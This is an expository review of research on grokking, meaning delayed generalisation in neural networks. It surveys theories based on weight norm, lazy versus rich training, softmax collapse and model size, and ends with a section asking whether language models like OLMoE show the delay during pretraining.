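Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. They fixed the norm, trained the network as well as possible at that norm, and repeated this for many values. Training loss plotted against the norm forms an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then drops and stays near zero. Test loss forms a U, with its lowest point in a narrow range of norms.

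A network that starts with weights above this range can fit its training data without moving towards it. Once the training loss is close to zero, almost nothing except weight decay changes the size of the weights. If weight decay has strength γ, the norm shrinks from its starting value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt), and it reaches the right size w_c after a time

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

For weights that start at twice the right size, this is 0.69/γ. Making weight decay ten times weaker makes the wait ten times longer.

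Liu's team tested this by training a small network to copy the outputs of another network of the same design, using 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice the standard size, the network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. The time to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. When the starting weights were half the standard size, the network always generalised quickly.

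But networks grok modular arithmetic from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues reply that the right weight size depends on how the network represents its inputs. If the embeddings are scattered at random, the later layers have to learn around p² separate cases for modulus p. Orderly embeddings reduce this to around p, which takes smaller weights, so a standard start is too large for the orderly solution. Liu and colleagues found that holding the weights at a small norm throughout training almost removed the delay in generalisation on an algorithmic task. They also produced delays on images and other ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights.

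*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the two theories disagree about whether a change in weight norm causes generalisation or results from it. In *Omnigrok*, the weights have to shrink before the network can generalise, whereas in Varma's theory the network finds an efficient circuit, and the weights can then shrink without harming accuracy.

### Fixed features and learned features

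Another group of theories attributes late generalisation to a late change in the network's features, which are the quantities that its earlier layers compute and its later layers use. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the features stay close to their random starting values, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. According to these theories, the network memorises during an early lazy period and generalises after a later rich one.

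Multiplying the network's output by a large fixed number makes training lazier. Tiny weight changes then produce large changes in the output, so the network can fit its data while its features barely move. In experiments on learning a polynomial, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports that a larger multiplier lengthened the delay before generalisation and a small one removed it. Changing the scale of the outputs or target values affected the learning curves in the same way as changing the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights may therefore cause grokking only because they make training lazy.

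*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) adds proofs for several setups with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Early in training, gradient descent tends towards solutions that overfit, and later it tends towards solutions that generalise. The paper leaves open whether other conditions can cause the same shift.

These results do not explain why lazy training fails on modular addition in particular. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to the fact that the symbols for the numbers are arbitrary. If someone renames all the numbers in the table at random, a lazily trained network has no features that suit the original names better than the new ones, so on average both tables are equally hard for it to learn. It would need features that work for every renaming at once, and no limited set of fixed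 features can do that.

The proof uses a version of the task where the network judges whether a proposed sum of two numbers is correct. Unless a lazy method trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, its average error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. A network that fits the same data with small weights and learned features can do much better. On the usual version of the task, the share of the table that is enough for such a network roughly halves each time the modulus becomes eight times larger. In their experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues also found that the features hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed a great deal.

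The evidence from output scale is less secure for transformers. The standard experiment also divides the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by the square of the multiplier. This is intended to keep the changes to the weights comparable, but *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that this correction fails with cross-entropy loss. A larger multiplier slowed grokking when the learning rate was adjusted, as the theory predicts, but a smaller one slowed it when the learning rate was held constant. Some of the effect that researchers had attributed to laziness may therefore come from the size of the training steps.

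### A delay with no features to learn

Linear regression, a much simpler model whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features, can produce the same curves. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that linear regression with weight decay, known as ridge regression, can fit its training data early, predict badly on new data for an arbitrarily long time, and eventually predict well.

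The delay arises when the model has many more weights than training examples, so the data determine the weights only in some directions. In a made-up model with two weights, suppose the second input is always zero in the training data but varies in the test data, and its correct weight is zero. Fitting the training examples quickly sets the first weight but doesn't change the second, so only weight decay shrinks the second from its random starting value, say 1. With a learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001, each step shrinks it by a ten-thousandth, and it takes about 23,000 steps to reach 0.1. Halving the weight decay doubles the time.

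In the general proof, the delay is also inversely proportional to weight decay and can be arbitrarily long. Starting from larger random weights lengthens it slightly. For the settings in the main experiments, with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the formula implies that test error stays above the target for at least about 12,000 steps. The measured times followed the predicted trends, and small two-layer networks behaved similarly. Xu and colleagues conclude that particular training conditions cause grokking, and that people can avoid it without changing the model or the learning algorithm.

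Even in linear models, generalisation can come late without weight decay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a model that draws a flat boundary between two classes, trained by plain gradient descent from any starting point. Late in training, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates, because the loss on the others has become tiny. If one class has many more of these nearby examples than the other, they push the boundary away from its correct position. The effect of this push fades as the weights grow, but the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. An error in the boundary's position at step 1,000 is therefore halved only at roughly step 1,000,000. The length of the delay depends on which examples lie near the boundary.

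These linear models have no hidden layers in which to build an algorithm, so a late rise in test accuracy is poor evidence that a network has discovered one. The linear models do not replace the lazy-to-rich account of modular addition, because Mohamadi's proof shows that a network with fixed features of the usual kind cannot generalise on that task from a small share of the data, however long it trains. The features have to change, and the linear models show how weak pressure on the weights can make a change slow.

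Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, connect the two. Their theory covers networks that train with squared error, the squared difference between output and target, and with weight decay. Because weight decay keeps pulling the outputs down, the network never fits its targets exactly, even when all its answers are right. For a two-layer network, the share of each part of the target that remains as error is

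2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how easily the current features can produce that part. With λ at 0.01, an easy part with Λ = 1 has about 2% of its target left as error, while a hard part with Λ = 0.02 has 50% left. In modular addition, the parts are waves of different frequencies. The remaining error keeps strengthening the features for these waves, and test accuracy rises once they are strong enough.

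The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by weight decay. Pracher's team tested this by training small networks on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of the two settings. Networks that grokked followed the prediction, and so did those in a smaller set of transformer runs, although the theory's assumptions do not strictly hold for transformers. When weight decay was too strong, networks failed to generalise, and at still higher values they failed to fit the training data.

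Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that ridge regression gives the same timing, so timing is not evidence for one mechanism over the other. Their better evidence comes from a network trained modulo 97, where wave patterns in the features kept getting clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was already high for much of that period. The theory still assumes that correcting the error in a wave strengthens the features for that wave, which fits the observations but does not follow from the mathematics.

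### When rounding stops the training

Cross-entropy loss causes a further problem in networks without weight decay. Once the network gets every training answer right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to enlarge the scores without changing any answer. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this naïve loss minimisation. They found that training updates soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the existing weights, especially in the output layer.

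Eventually the scores grow too far apart for the computer's arithmetic. Softmax takes the exponential of every score and adds up the results. If the correct answer's score is 17 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer adds only about 0.00000004 times as much to the sum as the correct one does. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, adding a number that small to 1 leaves exactly 1. When this happens with every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the correct answer's score up or down. Prieto's team call this softmax collapse.

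In networks trained on modular addition without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. With more precise arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further, so they did best with 64-bit arithmetic and worst with 16-bit. The researchers also imitated the collapse by setting the correct answer's part of the training signal to zero, and this stopped generalisation in much the same way.

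Greater precision only postpones the problem, so StableMax, a replacement for softmax, uses a function that grows much more slowly than the exponential. For a score of 20, the exponential is about 485 million, while the new function gives 21. Without weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 stayed at chance with ordinary softmax but grokked with StableMax. Their weight norm rose substantially while they generalised, so grokking does not require weights to shrink.

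StableMax made generalisation possible but still late. To remove the delay, Prieto and colleagues changed the optimiser so that it discards the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting. The researchers therefore think weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the growth of the scores. This effect takes a while because, at first, larger scores reduce the loss by more than larger weights increase the penalty.

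This is hard to reconcile with the theory that weight decay alone selects the general solution. It is compatible with the suggestion from Varma's team that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits. On that reading, the growth of the scores overwhelms a useful but weaker signal, which takes effect once the growth is removed.

Adaptive optimisers, which set a separate step size for each weight, can also produce slingshots, which are sudden spikes in the loss late in training. Some researchers proposed that these spikes cause grokking when there is no weight decay. But most of the runs by Varma's team grokked without slingshots, so they are not a general cause. Nanda's team had already traced slingshots to a rounding problem much like softmax collapse. Prieto's team suspect that a spike can push a network out of a partial collapse and let it keep learning.

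### Is falling rank a cause or a symptom?

Many studies have found that the rank of a network's weights falls at about the time it groks, meaning that the weights come to use fewer independent directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the fall in validation loss coincided with the start of this change. It suggests that weight decay causes generalisation by pushing the weights towards low rank, but the timing alone does not show whether falling rank is the cause.

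Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, examined the timing more closely in 29 one-layer transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. All of them fitted their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of one of the main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, however late that was. The fall began about 1,900 steps before the network reached 95%, but by then test accuracy had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. The rank fell much less in networks that memorised and never grokked.

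Mehendale and Chopra also forced the weights to have low rank from the start. If falling rank caused grokking, this should have made grokking happen earlier. The usual way to limit a matrix's rank is to write it as a product of two thinner matrices, which changes training even when the product can still have full rank. They therefore compared each limited network with one that used the same kind of product without a limit. Limiting the matrix to 32 directions, more than twice the 13 it finally needs, made almost no difference, with average times of 14,350 and 14,100 steps. Tighter limits made grokking less reliable. Limiting the embedding did more harm, with 15 of 20 such networks failing to grok.

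In a simpler network without attention, writing the first layer as a product of matrices made grokking seven to eight times faster even at full rank. Anybody who had compared a rank-limited version only with the ordinary network would have wrongly credited this speed-up to low rank. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a sign of grokking but does not cause it. Their experiments rule out the claim that low rank by itself makes generalisation come earlier. But limiting rank from the first step might block the route to a good solution, so discarding unneeded directions later in training could still help.

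The simpler network is also a problem for any theory that ties the delay to weight decay. Trained with squared error, it reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with decay of 0.1, so more weight decay does not always shorten the delay. At the usual setting, its weight norm grew throughout training. Squared error penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so the outputs cannot keep growing as they do with cross-entropy. This may be why such a network needs no weight decay to grok.

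### General causes and special conditions

The mechanism in the linear models is the most general of these. When a model has more weights than its data can determine, training barely constrains the weights in some directions, and weak pressures change them slowly along those directions. Cross-entropy loss rewards confidence, and this tendency is just as general. Either one produces a visible delay only if the model fits nearly all its examples early and then keeps training on them. Softmax collapse also requires the loss on a large share of the examples to be practically zero.

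The circuit efficiency explanation is partly general. Any network should need larger weights to store more separate facts, but a single critical dataset size makes sense only if one rule covers every example. Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of efficiency and learning speed to carry over to realistic networks. They add that such networks combine many circuits, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, and that efficiency is harder to define without perfect training accuracy, which these networks seldom reach. The sharp jump in modular arithmetic depends on the lack of any intermediate solution between memorisation, which is learned quickly but needs large weights, and the general rule, which is learned slowly but needs smaller ones. A task with many partial rules could show a series of small improvements instead.

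The case for lazy training depends on the details of the toy setup. Lazy training can occur in many networks, but the proof that it must fail on modular addition relies on the numbers being arbitrary symbols, so that a network's initial features don't help it generalise. Large starting weights are also a choice, and in ordinary tasks such as image recognition the standard weights are usually small enough to avoid the delay. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay by changing only how the numbers entered the network. Instead of using a separate input for each of the 113 numbers, they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, which made the examples harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay.

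## When does the delay disappear?

Besides changing how the numbers enter a network, researchers have removed the delay by adjusting ordinary training settings, adding data or choosing a smaller network. This matters for the question of scale because engineers tune large networks carefully and train them on as much data as they can get.

### A map of training settings

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) sorts training runs into four outcomes. In comprehension, the network fits its training data and generalises at about the same time. In grokking, it generalises much later. In memorisation, it fits the training data but never generalises, and in confusion it fails to fit even the training data.

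They began with a very small model in two parts. The first part stores an embedding for each number from 0 to 9. The model adds the embeddings of two numbers, and the second part, the decoder, turns the result into an answer. The task was addition, with 45 of the 55 possible pairs of numbers used for training and the other ten for validation. The model generalises when its embeddings are evenly spaced, because the embeddings of 5 and 9 then add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 therefore also gets 5 + 9 right.

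Training can lower the loss by organising the embeddings or by fitting the decoder to disorganised ones. Liu's team varied the learning rates of both parts and the decoder's weight decay. Networks memorised when the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. When the team varied weight decay, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on the resulting maps. The team concluded that grokking is probably an undesirable result of badly chosen settings.

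They found much the same in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. It grokked when the embeddings and the other layers trained with the same settings. Moderate weight decay on the other layers made it generalise much earlier, as did dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. With enough dropout, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay vanished. Weight decay and dropout are both standard remedies for overfitting.

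### Images, film reviews and molecules

If poor settings cause the delay, researchers should be able to produce it on ordinary data by making the settings worse. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues did this by cutting the training set and enlarging the starting weights. They produced the delay with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative, and with molecules, for which it had to predict an electrical property.

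| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 (of 60,000) | 9 times the standard size | Test accuracy rose long after training accuracy |
| Film reviews | 1,000 (of 50,000) | 6 times | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| Molecules | 200 | 3 times | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

The effect was weak on film reviews, where the network improved gradually instead of suddenly. With standard starting weights, none of the three tasks showed a delay. More data also reduced the delay. On the full set of reviews, and on larger sets of molecules, training loss and test loss responded to the size of the weights in much the same way, so large starting weights could no longer make a network do well on the training data and badly on the test data. On the digits, the time to generalise rose steeply as the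 training set shrank towards a minimum size, as it does on algebra tables.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to how much each task depends on learning good features. They say that good features raise accuracy from 95% to 100% on handwritten digits, but from guessing to 100% on modular addition. The team tested this by blending each image with an artificial one that encoded the correct answer. Even this much better input hardly changed the training or test loss, so the raw pixels must already have been nearly good enough.

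By this reasoning, language could be a good place to look for grokking, because a language model has to learn useful embeddings for words that start out as arbitrary symbols. But the team had seen no clear sign of it in large language models. They suggested that language may not have a tidy best representation like addition does, and that pretraining saves a model from learning its representations from scratch for each task.

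### Recovery from a bad start

In 2023 Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued from these results that grokking comes from a moderately bad training setup, one that leads the network to memorise first but has some weak pressure that eventually corrects the mistake. Pope thought an ideal network would generalise straight away and never grok. Pope had once hoped that grokking would expose the basic mechanism of generalisation, but now thought it was probably an unimportant side effect of how people train these networks.

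Whoever trains a very capable AI system will presumably use a good setup. Researchers have spent years tuning networks for handwritten digits, which would explain why those networks don't normally grok. Nobody has put the same effort into algebra tables. Pope therefore saw no reason to expect more from studying grokking than from studying generalisation on ordinary images or text. Pope also thought the choice between memorising and following the one correct rule was too extreme. A practical network can usually learn any of several rules that work to some extent on new examples, and the important question is which one it learns.

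Pope also thought that people overstate how sudden grokking is. Graphs usually show it on a logarithmic time axis, which squeezes the later steps together. In OpenAI's division run, the "jump" lasted for about 90% of the million training steps. Grokking can be much more abrupt in runs with weight decay.

Pope tested whether a network needs some weak pressure to correct its memorised solution, and tried to remove all such pressure. Pope trained the network on modular addition with no weight decay and a low learning rate. Each step used every training example to avoid random differences between batches, and 64-bit arithmetic for the loss to avoid rounding errors. The network memorised the training data but had not generalised after 30,000 steps.

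A reader commented that a network without weight decay might need a million or even ten million steps to generalise, and asked whether Pope claimed to have prevented generalisation or only the delay before it. Pope meant generalisation, and replied that 30,000 steps had been enough for the same task with batches of 50 examples, or with a much higher learning rate. Both changes make training noisier, which can discourage overfitting. Anything in training that discourages overfitting is called regularisation, and Nanda and colleagues likewise found that their networks did not grok without it.

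Still, the objection is a good one. OpenAI's division run, also without weight decay, remained near chance at step 30,000. Prieto's team also found that more precise arithmetic helped networks without weight decay to generalise further, so 64-bit arithmetic does not simply remove a helpful source of noise. Pope's run shows that a network can stay in a memorised state for a long time when little pushes it out, but it does not show that the network would have stayed there indefinitely.

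In another exchange, a commenter doubted that anyone could remove the delay on modular addition and keep the generalisation, even with regularisation, unless the network started with embeddings from one that had already grokked. The commenter then remembered that *Omnigrok* had done it by holding the weights at a small size. Somebody else asked whether engineers could get better results by aiming for grokking, using large models, strong regularisation and long training. Pope advised against it because the methods that speed up grokking are mostly ordinary good practice, such as tuning the settings and adding data.

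Pope has a strong case about the delay itself. Liu's maps, Prieto's optimiser and the linear models from Xu's team all support the view that better training shortens or removes it. The argument is a weaker objection to studying what the networks learn. A network that generalises at once has still learned some rule, and we can't tell which one from the absence of a delay. "Bad setup" also suggests that the settings alone decide the outcome, but the random seed, the choice of examples and the size of the network can also change it.

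### The same settings, different outcomes

Many grokking papers show one or a few training runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead measured how often runs succeed. Ootani took a transformer with 11,856 parameters (weights) that had already trained on a little web text, and trained it further on modular arithmetic with moduli up to 10. Ootani repeated most experiments with ten or more random seeds, which determined which examples were in the training set and the order in which the network saw them.

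Ootani counts a run as grokking if it reaches 70% accuracy on held-out entries, whether or not there was a long delay. In the training curves for addition, memorisation came only slightly before generalisation. The success rates therefore show how often this network generalises, but give little indication of how long after memorisation it does so.

For addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table as training data, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% with decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1. A claim that a network can or cannot learn a task therefore means little without the training settings.

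The amount of data mattered just as much. One task was to compute ab + cd modulo 10 from four digits, which has 10,000 possible inputs. All five runs succeeded when trained on 40% of the inputs, so the network was large enough to learn the task, but none of ten runs succeeded with about 8%. Ootani also split the task between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, and gave each 80 examples. At the better weight decay setting, the pair succeeded in all ten runs, while a single network trained on 160 examples of the full task failed in all ten. Those 160 examples covered only 1.6% of the full task's possible inputs, whereas 80 examples covered 80% of the possible inputs for each smaller task.

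Even rounding errors could decide whether a run succeeded. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, which alters the last digits of the result. Going from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. One run's accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The success rate hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, again with almost no effect on the total number of successes.

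Some of these reversals are smaller than they sound. The addition table modulo 10 has only 100 entries, of which about 20 were held out, so a single answer can move a run across the 70% threshold. But single runs can still mislead. Early ones led Ootani to think that the number of threads affected the success rate and that graphics processors suppressed grokking, and both effects disappeared when more seeds were compared. It is unknown whether rounding matters as much in large networks, though Ootani suggests that its effects may average out over many parameters.

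In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) changed only the choice of training examples. Their transformer grokked addition modulo 97 when trained on a random half of the table. They then chose the half so that a + b and b + a were always both in the training set or both held out. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten runs with this split.

The two training sets were the same size, but the second contained less information. A random half of the table includes at least one version of about three quarters of the distinct sums, while the paired half includes only half of them, each in both versions. When the researchers kept fewer of the pairs together, grokking gradually returned. A critical dataset size measured in examples is therefore only a rough guide, because the number needed depends on how much information the examples share.

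### Larger networks on the same data

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) asked whether making a network larger has a similar effect to training it for longer. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises as the network starts to overfit, and then falls again. It can appear as training continues or as network size increases. The researchers trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 and compared them after the same number of training steps. As width increased, test loss fell a little, rose sharply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again, a pattern they called model-wise grokking.

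Their explanation is that a network learns several patterns at different speeds. It first learns shortcuts that work on new examples, such as that zero divided by anything is zero. It then memorises examples, and last it learns the general rule, which eventually dominates. Pope was unconvinced, because larger networks are already known to learn faster and generalise better in the same number of steps. Pope also complained that "different speeds" merely redescribes what happened. One of the paper's authors accepted the first point and replied that the aim had been to describe grokking and double descent in the same terms.

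Speeds are a more useful explanation if researchers can measure them separately and use them to make predictions. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, did this for division modulo a prime. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of each table, with ten seeds for each combination of size and prime. All the networks in the main experiment used dropout and strong weight decay.

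To measure memorisation time, Song and Ye gave a network the same number of examples with random answers, which it could only memorise, and counted the epochs until it got 99% of them right. Generalisation time was the number of epochs a network needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out entries of the real table. The generalisation delay in a run was the time between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. They considered a size to grok consistently if all ten runs had a delay.

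The networks fell into three regimes by size. The smallest failed to learn even the training data within the time allowed. Somewhat larger ones generalised at once, and still larger ones grokked on the same data. Grokking began at a larger size than memorising the data required, because many networks with enough room to memorise learned the rule faster than they could memorise the data.

For p = 113, the division table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, and half of them, 6,328, form the training set. The network's output can be any of 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs, so a random answer contains log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits of information. Memorising the training set therefore takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye found that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits of random data per parameter. At that rate, about 55,000 parameters are enough to store every training answer.

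Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) epochs

A network with little room to spare memorises very slowly. Generalisation also took less time in larger networks, but the time fell only a little faster than in proportion to the number of parameters. For p = 113, the fitted formulas give these approximate times:

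| Capacity filled by the data | Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110,000 | 3,100 | 240 |
| 20% | 276,000 | 110 | 90 |
| 10% | 552,000 | 37 | 40 |

Memorisation is about 85 times faster in the largest of these networks than in the smallest, but generalisation is only six times faster. The smallest network learns the rule long before it could have memorised the table, while in the largest, memorisation is slightly faster than generalisation.

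The formulas are rough. At 49% of capacity, two networks took more than 10,000 epochs to memorise, about four times as long as the formula gives. This is partly because the fit left out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. A second fit, over a different range of sizes, gives memorisation times of about 14 epochs at 10% of capacity and 6,800 at 50%. With either fit, the smaller network generalises first and the larger one memorises first.

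Song and Ye then checked whether the network size at which the two measured times cross predicts the size at which consistent grokking begins. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988, but grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. There is less evidence for other settings. For example, when the researchers varied network depth, they could make the comparison in only two of 25 cases.

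Some of these delays are too short for most people to call grokking. For p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters had a delay in all ten runs, but the shortest was two epochs. A network may fit its training examples slightly before it generalises without having gone through a separate period of memorisation. In one run at 10% of capacity, the network fitted the training data at epoch 55 and generalised at epoch 95. Dropout and strong weight decay probably kept the delays short, as they did for Liu's team. The study is therefore better evidence about which process finishes first than about the very long delays that made grokking famous.

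### When no size groks

The two formulas also imply that no network of any size should grok consistently above a prime of about 168, where the fitted curves no longer cross, though the 95% interval is wide (149 to 193). A larger prime means a larger table, which only a larger network can memorise quickly, but a network of that size also learns the rule quickly. Memorisation time cannot fall below a few epochs, however much spare capacity a network has, whereas generalisation time keeps falling as the network grows.

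Song and Ye tested this on primes they had not used for the fit. The delay became brief and inconsistent, without a sharp cut-off. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. Consistent grokking still occurred at five combinations of size and prime above the predicted limit, with primes of 173, 181 and 191. With a prime of 197, delays of one to six epochs still occurred in 31 of the 177 runs in the main set, and eight of ten runs at one further size had a short delay.

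Reducing the data brought consistent grokking back at modulus 197. Grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table instead of half, and at about 107,000 with 25%. Tian and colleagues saw a similar trend when they raised the modulus from 97 to 1,997. Memorisation without generalisation disappeared, grokking occurred mainly at intermediate moduli, and immediate generalisation became the main outcome at the largest ones.

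So a larger model on a fixed dataset favours the delay, and more data removes it. Practical training increases both. If the formulas hold, doubling the parameters along with the number of bits in the data leaves the filled share of capacity unchanged, so memorisation takes the same number of epochs, while generalisation time falls by about 60%. Scaling up the model and the data together therefore moves training on this task towards immediate generalisation.

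Extending this to language models would be a large step. The experiments covered networks of up to about 32 million parameters learning one exact rule, and nobody has a comparable formula for generalisation time on natural text. Song and Ye describe defining and measuring one as a major future project. Their times also count repeated passes through the data, whereas single-pass pretraining makes about one. The conditions that favour a delay are more likely to arise later, when engineers train a large model repeatedly on a small, specialised dataset, although pretraining may already have given the model the features it needs.

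## Do language models show the delay during pretraining?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained an open language model on 5.13 trillion tokens from a collection of 4.06 trillion, so the model was trained on most of the text once and about a quarter of it twice. OpenAI's division network was trained on each of its equations about 110,000 times. Because pretraining repeats its text so little, anyone looking for grokking there first has to decide what would count as grokking.

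### What the original definition needs

The original definition assumes a fixed training set and held-out examples of the same kind, so it is hard to apply to text that a model sees only once.

During the first pass through the data, the training loss at each step is measured on text that is new to the model. A falling training loss therefore already shows some generalisation, and there is no early period in which the model fits its training set without generalising. The effect of seeing a particular passage also fades. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats and compared its loss on passages from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. The advantage on earlier passages was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after the model had seen them, and had mostly disappeared after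 one to five billion. Larger models may retain traces of passages for longer, but the team did not test this.

Pretraining also lacks a test set that matches the training data. Researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions that look different from web pages. A late rise in a benchmark score may be out-of-distribution generalisation, or it may only mean that the model has learned to handle the question format.

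The average loss can hide a delay in learning any one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.005, so the loss curve looks flat.

Researchers could still test this strictly by writing exercises that follow one rule, adding a random half of them to the training text, repeatedly if necessary, and keeping the other half out. The model would grok in the original sense if it got the added exercises right while staying near chance on the held-out ones, then mastered the held-out ones much later. Studies so far have used substitutes for this design, and their results depend heavily on which substitute they used.

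### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delays in ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMoE. The model has 6.9 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. Each layer contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them.

The researchers took 10,000 training passages and 10,000 benchmark questions in each of four subjects: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a cut-off and stayed within 0.05 of its final value from then on. They set the cut-off separately for each subject, so that 20% to 25% of the passages in each would qualify before the last checkpoint.

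To measure generalisation, the researchers first briefly instruction-tuned each checkpoint, which means training it further on example questions and answers, because the untuned checkpoints followed instructions too poorly to test. They counted a question as learned from the point after which the tuned model kept getting it right, with at most one later mistake. They also removed the 10% of questions that looked most likely to have been in the training text.

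Passages settled at very different times. Benchmark scores were unstable at first and improved steadily only after many passages had settled. Mathematics and code needed more settled passages for this than the other two subjects did. Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not produce global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data together and later generalises on most test questions together.

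They then looked for local delays. They sorted passages by the checkpoint at which they settled, sorted questions in the same way, and matched each group of passages with one group of questions. The matching used a separate model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and it maximised the total similarity across all the pairs. The later conference version, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), *Grokking in Pretraining?*, gives these steps for four pairs in mathematics:

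| Passages settled | Matched questions settled | Delay | Second time divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 25 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 3.9 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 2.5 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 2.3 |

The delays last many steps, but they are short relative to the time before them. In the division run, the ratio of delay to prior time was about 1,000. The largest ratio in the table is the least certain because it spans only one gap between checkpoints, so those questions could have settled at any time between steps 5,000 and 125,000.

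### Can sorting create a delay?

The word "memorised" is misleading here. Li and colleagues checked their cut-off on the chemistry text by trying values from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 22% on average. A model that sampled tokens with these probabilities would reproduce a 20-token sentence exactly about once in ten trillion attempts.

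Most of the passages in each group were probably also new to the model when their loss settled, unless it settled mainly because the model had just seen them. The checkpoints run to step 1,100,000, so by step 5,000 the model had seen less than 1% of its shuffled collection. By step 370,000 it had seen at most about 43%. Li and colleagues accept that the loss may settle before the model sees a text, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. In that case, the model generalises first to new text and later to exam questions, and the delay is between the two.

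Sorting also determines the shape of the curves. If researchers select questions because the model gets them right from step 490,000 onwards, accuracy on those questions has to jump at about step 490,000. The passages' loss curves flatten when they do for the same reason. The sudden jump in each pair is therefore not evidence that the model changed suddenly.

Either event could have come first, but the choice of pairs favoured a delay. The researchers concentrated on passages that settled early because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards, but they also leave more time for the questions to settle later. If nine passage groups were matched at random with nine question groups, the four earliest passage groups would all be paired with later question groups about 21% of the time.

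Random matching does not fully explain the result, however. In the real pairs, passages learned later also went with questions learned later, and random matching would produce both that order and four positive delays only about 2% of the time. The matching may have paired passages and questions by difficulty, since simple passages resemble simple questions and the model learns both relatively early. That would be a real relationship, but it would not mean that learning the passages led to a delayed understanding of the questions.

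The length of the delay also depends partly on the criteria chosen. A stricter cut-off for passages would mean they count as settled later, which would shorten the delay, while a stricter rule for questions would lengthen it.

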